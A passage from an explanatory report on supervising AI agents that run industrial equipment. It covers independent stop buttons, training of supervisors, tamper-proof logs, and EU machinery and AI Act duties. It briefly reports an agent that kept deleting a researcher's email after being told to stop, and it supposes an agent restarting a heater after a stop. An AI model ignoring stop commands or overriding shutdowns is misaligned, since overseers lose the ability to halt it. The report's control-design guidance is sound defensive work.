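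People also disagree about what should trigger an alarm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The vessel's engineers should therefore define exceptions with numbers, such as two sensors that differ by more than 2°C, so that the alarm doesn't depend on who is on shift.

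#### Loss of skill

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Experienced operators lose this skill if they only monitor the process. Some automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have the same knowledge.

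*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The experiments described here can't test that claim, because their tasks lasted minutes and skills fade over months or years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that most oversight research is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Given these limits, a plant needs to measure how well its own supervisors perform.

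### A stop that works without the agent or network

The vessel needs two kinds of stop. The first makes the gateway refuse all the agent's commands, and the simple controller brings the contents back to 70°C. The second directly cuts the heater's power and opens the cooling valve. A supervisor who merely distrusts the agent should use the first, because an unnecessary shutdown could ruin the batch.

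Neither stop should depend on the agent's cooperation. A message telling the agent to stop is only another input to the model, and Yan's paper mentions an agent that kept deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop. The button that removes the agent's authority has to act on the gateway. The button that stops the equipment should be beside the vessel, with its own wires to the contactor and valve, so it works even when the network, gateway and PLC have all failed.

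A remote supervisor's button depends on the network, so the plant also has to act when the connection is lost. For example, the supervisor's station could send the gateway a signal every ten seconds. If the gateway receives none for a minute, it removes the agent's authority and sounds a local alarm. If the gateway fails, the simple controller has to detect this and take over without a command from it.

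After a stop, the gateway should discard every waiting command, and only a person who has checked the vessel should be able to restore the agent's authority. Otherwise the agent could treat the stop as a fault and try to restart the heater.

If the agent stopped on all 30 vessels at once, one person would have far too many to run by hand. The simple controllers have to control most of them while people deal with the few that need attention. The best test is to disconnect the agent and the network during a harmless batch and see whether every vessel returns to 70°C. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" also applies, because a supervisor must be able to tell immediately which controller is active.

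### Practice in manual operation

Emergencies will not give the supervisors enough practice. At 0.4 trips per vessel a year, 30 vessels have 12 trips a year, so five supervisors sharing the shifts would each deal with two or three. A better agent would leave them even less practice, which is why Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

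Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. For the vessel, a supervisor could take one batch from 70 to 75°C by hand each week, with the trip still active. The supervisor should practise handling dangerous faults in the simulator, where an exercise might allow eight minutes to find a stuck valve. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

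Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge advises that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an asset because few procedures or automated systems would work without it. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. For example, a supervisor who knows how the vessel normally sounds may notice that the stirrer has stopped before seeing it on a screen.

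Simulator practice also provides evidence for the staffing plan. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and failures need testing. If supervisors in the simulator spend nine minutes on each exception rather than five, 30 vessels will keep one supervisor busy 90% of the time, and exceptions will take an average of 90 minutes to resolve, including the wait.

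For these tests, supervisors can know beforehand that some exceptions on their screens will be exercises, and learn soon afterwards which ones were. The tests should not involve secretly putting faults into the working agent. Bainbridge warns that deliberately making a computer fail more often would teach operators to distrust it.

### Logs that allow people to reconstruct an event

Suppose the trip cuts the heater's power on one vessel. The records might look like this:

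| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Agent | Requests 80°C |
| 14:02:10 | Gateway | Accepts; sensors read 78.1 and 78.3°C |
| 14:02:11 | PLC | Confirms a setpoint of 80°C |
| 14:09:40 | Local panel | A technician switches the heater to manual |
| 14:21:05 | Trip | Cuts the power at 86°C |

Someone with only the first three records and the last would probably blame the agent, but the local panel's record shows that the heater was no longer following the agent's setpoint. The clocks also have to agree, because if the panel's clock ran ten minutes slow, the technician would appear to have switched to manual before the agent made its request.

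CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For the vessel, the record must also include the versions of the model and prompt, the limits in force, the gateway's reasons, the measured temperature, every alarm and every human action, including small corrections to a setpoint. The logged inputs must be the readings the agent received, which may differ from what the sensor measured.

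The agent's account helps people understand its plan but is poor evidence of what happened. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' best screen records the commands an agent issues and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. The vessel's gateway, PLC and trip should likewise send their records to a store that the agent can't change or delete.

After a trip, somebody should copy the records before restarting the vessel, because some equipment overwrites old data. To test the logs, an engineer could choose a past command at random once a month, from a shift they didn't work, and try to explain why the agent sent it, what the equipment did and who knew about it. If the engineer can't, the plant needs to find out which record is missing.

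## What law and standards demand

The European Union will require some of the records a plant needs to reconstruct an accident. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Among other things, it requires machines to keep a log of interventions and of each new version of their safety software for five years after the upload.

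The regulation does not require a person to approve each action a machine takes, but the manufacturer has to show that the machine is safe without that approval. For some safety functions that use machine learning, an outside body has to check the evidence.

### Machines in the European Union

The law defines machinery as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. The depot's conveyor clearly qualifies. The heated vessel probably does too, because a motor turns its stirrer, but a heated tank with no moving parts would not. Machines designed specially for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt, but that exemption probably would not cover a trial on a working production line.

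European Union law normally allows a machine to start only when somebody deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode, however, a machine may start, restart after a stop or change its operating conditions without intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The depot's agent may therefore restart the belt by itself only if something prevents a restart while a worker is reaching in.

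Several other requirements affect a machine that takes commands from an agent:

| Requirement | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A wrong setpoint has to meet a fixed limit or a trip |
| Connecting another device, even a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation | The server that runs the agent is such a device |
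| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | An agent for station 3 has no means of stopping station 4 |
| Nobody, including the machine itself, may change settings in a way that could create a hazard | The agent cannot raise the trip's 86°C limit |
| Losing the network must not lead to a hazardous situation | The simple controller takes over |
| The emergency stop must work in every mode, and only as a backup to other protection | A stop button does not replace the trip |
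| The design should avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | A person watching a screen all shift is a poor safeguard |

The third requirement applies to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. If a machine with such a control system has software-based safety systems, it must also record data on their safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

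These requirements resemble the engineering advice in earlier sections, but they set no failure rate like the vessel's 1 in 4,000. The manufacturer has to assess the risk and defend the result. The European Union also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective fully, but the design must then come as close as possible. This gives manufacturers some room to use new technology, but it also leaves more room for disagreement with inspectors.

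### Who checks the machine

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves and then declare that they comply. Two lists in the regulation's Annex I contain the exceptions.

Part B of the annex includes logic units for safety functions, such as the safety controller in the vessel's trip, and devices that detect people. A manufacturer can assess these products itself only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products.

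Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms in draft minutes that these components always require assessment by a notified body. If the learned safety function is built into a machine, the notified body needs to assess only that function.

It is still unclear which AI counts as self-evolving. The recitals of the EU regulation exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A vision model that stops a robot when it sees a person might have been trained once and then frozen. Such a model seems to meet the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it may not meet the second because nobody programmed its rule for recognising people.

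Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the regulation concerns what a system is capable of, not only when it learns, so a frozen model could still need assessment by a notified body. Intertek would gain business if more products needed outside assessment, but the regulation's wording allows this reading.

Official guidance on AI safety functions is not settled. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from the compliance software seller IBF Solutions, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters of a new guide on 5 November 2026. The group did not endorse the chapter on AI safety functions because its drafters had not fully agreed on it. The guide will not be legally binding.

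The dispute may matter less than it seems for the vision model, because a device that detects people is on the Part B list anyway. Its manufacturer would need a notified body under either reading unless an official standard covers learned detectors. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to recognise standards under the new regulation.

The vessel's agent avoids this problem because it performs no safety function. An operator who lets a learned model take over part of the trip's function can expect a longer and less predictable approval process.

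### Mobile robots and humanoids

European Union rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as warehouse robots, come close to requiring supervision by exception. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to danger and lets that person stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is inactive.

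The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the remote commands must work only when the supervisor can see the robot and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. A supervisor at home who gets an alert but has no camera view could not restart the robot. The robot must also perform its safety functions itself, even while following the supervisor's commands. It must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or, at some sites, do both.

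The regulation sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. A company could meet every rule on the supervisory function and still have a supervisor who reaches 45% of urgent exceptions too late, as in the example with 30 vessels. The risk assessment therefore has to include staffing.

Walking humanoids will find it harder to comply, because machinery must be stable enough not to fall over and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. The Unitree robot in the Siemens study relies on balancing software to stay upright, so its manufacturer would have to show that a fall could not hurt anyone. IBF Solutions reports that the guide's notes on autonomous mobile machines are also unfinished.

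Cars and trucks are mostly outside the Machinery Regulation, so a driverless truck needs approval under road vehicle and traffic law.

### Voluntary standards and legal duties

A law sets a result that a company must achieve, and a standard describes one way to achieve it. In the European Union, compliance with standards is voluntary, so a manufacturer may use a different method if its technical file shows that the machine meets the legal requirements.

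Following a standard can still bring a legal advantage. A standard is called harmonised if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Without that reference, the manufacturer has to show itself that the machine meets them. For products on the Part B list, a manufacturer that departs from the harmonised standards also has to pay a notified body.

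The distance formulas in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 are useful engineering evidence, but publication by ISO alone does not create the legal presumption of conformity. A supplier who claims to meet the standard should therefore be able to say whether the EU has recognised that edition, and for which requirements.

The same applies to the next edition of IEC 61508 and to ISO/IEC TS 22440, the draft standards for AI in safety functions. Even when both are finished, a manufacturer in the EU will still need a notified body to assess a self-evolving safety function.

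### When connecting an agent makes the operator a manufacturer

An operator who adds an agent to an existing machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification". For the vessel, the test would work like this:

1. The operator changes the vessel after it has entered service. Connecting software counts, because the change can be physical or digital.
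2. The vessel's manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. Here, the agent could request a dangerous temperature.
4. The new risk requires a protective device that involves modifying the existing safety control system. Extra measures for stability or mechanical strength would also count.

If all four are true, the operator must assess the risks, prepare the documents, complete the right conformity assessment and declare that the vessel complies. The European Union does not require new tests for parts of an installation that the change does not affect.

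If the original trip already covers the new risk, the modification probably isn't substantial. An operator can't avoid the duties by leaving out a trip that the vessel needs, because the test depends on which protection the risk requires, not on what the operator installs.

Updates can be easier if the manufacturer plans for them. Its risk assessment should cover the software changes it foresees when it sells the machine, and those changes are not substantial modifications. A buyer should ask which updates the assessment covers. A claim that it covers all future models would be hard to defend.

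A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a factory cannot avoid the rules by building its own machines.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to remove machinery from most of its direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

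For other products, the high-risk duties still come directly from the AI Act, but they start later than planned. A table by FEDIL, an industry federation, lists human oversight, automatic logging and risk management among the delayed duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone AI systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

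Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, and the July amendment did not change it. Machinery manufacturers will have to meet the Commission's version of this duty, so an operator who designs a plant for minimal oversight in 2027 may have to adapt the plant in 2028.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which is part of the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. A system used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

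The vessel's agent might or might not count as a safety component. Its purpose is to improve production, but an inspector who considers it alone would find that its failure could release toxic vapour. In the vessel as a whole, the trip would normally stop the heater first. The amendment does not specify how much weight to give such protection. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Until the question is settled, an operator who claims the agent is not a safety component should have evidence that the trip works independently of it.

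### Medical devices

In the United States, the FDA clears automated insulin dosing for particular products, so its decisions do not give general permission for AI that doses without approval.

UpDoc's clearance is also narrow. Dosing has to stay deterministic, so the company could not use its pre-agreed plan for software changes to let the language model choose doses. The clearance is therefore weak support for an agent that prescribes on its own.

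In the EU, the high-risk duties for medical AI start in August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then may keep selling the same system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model would probably be such a change.

This exception gives manufacturers a reason to keep a tested version, which also preserves the evidence for that version. But a manufacturer might put off a safety improvement to avoid the new duties.

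The July amendment also creates a category for notified bodies that assess emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". Developers of medical agents should check early that their chosen body has authority in that category.

### When several firms share responsibility

Suppose one company supplies a language model, a second builds it into a control system for the vessel, and a third runs the plant. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for compliance. The manufacturer is normally the company that sells the complete machine under its own name, but it is the plant operator if the operator built the machine for its own use or substantially modified it. A company that supplies only a general-purpose model would usually not be the manufacturer.

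A manufacturer may have to answer for an AI model it cannot inspect. For high-risk systems that the AI Act covers directly, such as many medical devices, the provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this disclosure duty by clearly prohibiting high-risk use of its system, so a developer should read the supplier's terms before building on its model.

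These duties do not apply directly to machinery, and they are not among the AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over. A company that builds an agent into a machine has to negotiate the same protection itself. Its contract should cover known failures, access for testing, notice of changes and how long the supplier will keep a given version available.

Even when the companies comply, who compensates an injured worker depends on national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026. All three companies would need the logs to show whose part failed.

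### Where approval is and is not required

| Setting | Main rule | Date or status in December 2026 | Effect on minimal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machine with conventional safety functions | Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Allowed if the manufacturer shows that automatic operation is safe |
| EU machine with a self-evolving safety function | Machinery Regulation, Annex I Part A | Same date; guidance unfinished | Allowed after assessment by a notified body |
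| Autonomous mobile robot in the EU | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Same date; guidance unfinished | Allowed with an active supervisory function, where relevant, and an enclosure or obstacle detection |
| High-risk AI in EU machinery | Requirements the Commission must add | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the final wording |
| High-risk AI in EU critical infrastructure | AI Act | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Human oversight required |
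| High-risk AI in EU medical devices | AI Act and medical device law | AI Act duties start on 2 August 2028 | Human oversight required |
| Automated insulin dosing in the US | FDA clearance | Available for individual products | Allowed within the cleared use |
| Ordering agent in the EU | Outside the Machinery Regulation | No machinery duties | Mostly a matter for company limits and contracts |

The owner of a US warehouse that uses the same robot has to check federal and state workplace safety law before removing a person from the process, because the EU's machinery rules do not apply there.

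Ordering agents are the clearest gap in the machinery rules. An agent that only places orders has no moving parts and performs no safety function, so the rules don't cover it, even if its mistakes fill a depot or leave a hospital without supplies. Whether the buyer has to pay for a mistaken order depends largely on its contract with the supplier. A company can reduce the risk by agreeing with the supplier on a maximum order and a cancellation period before the agent places its first order.
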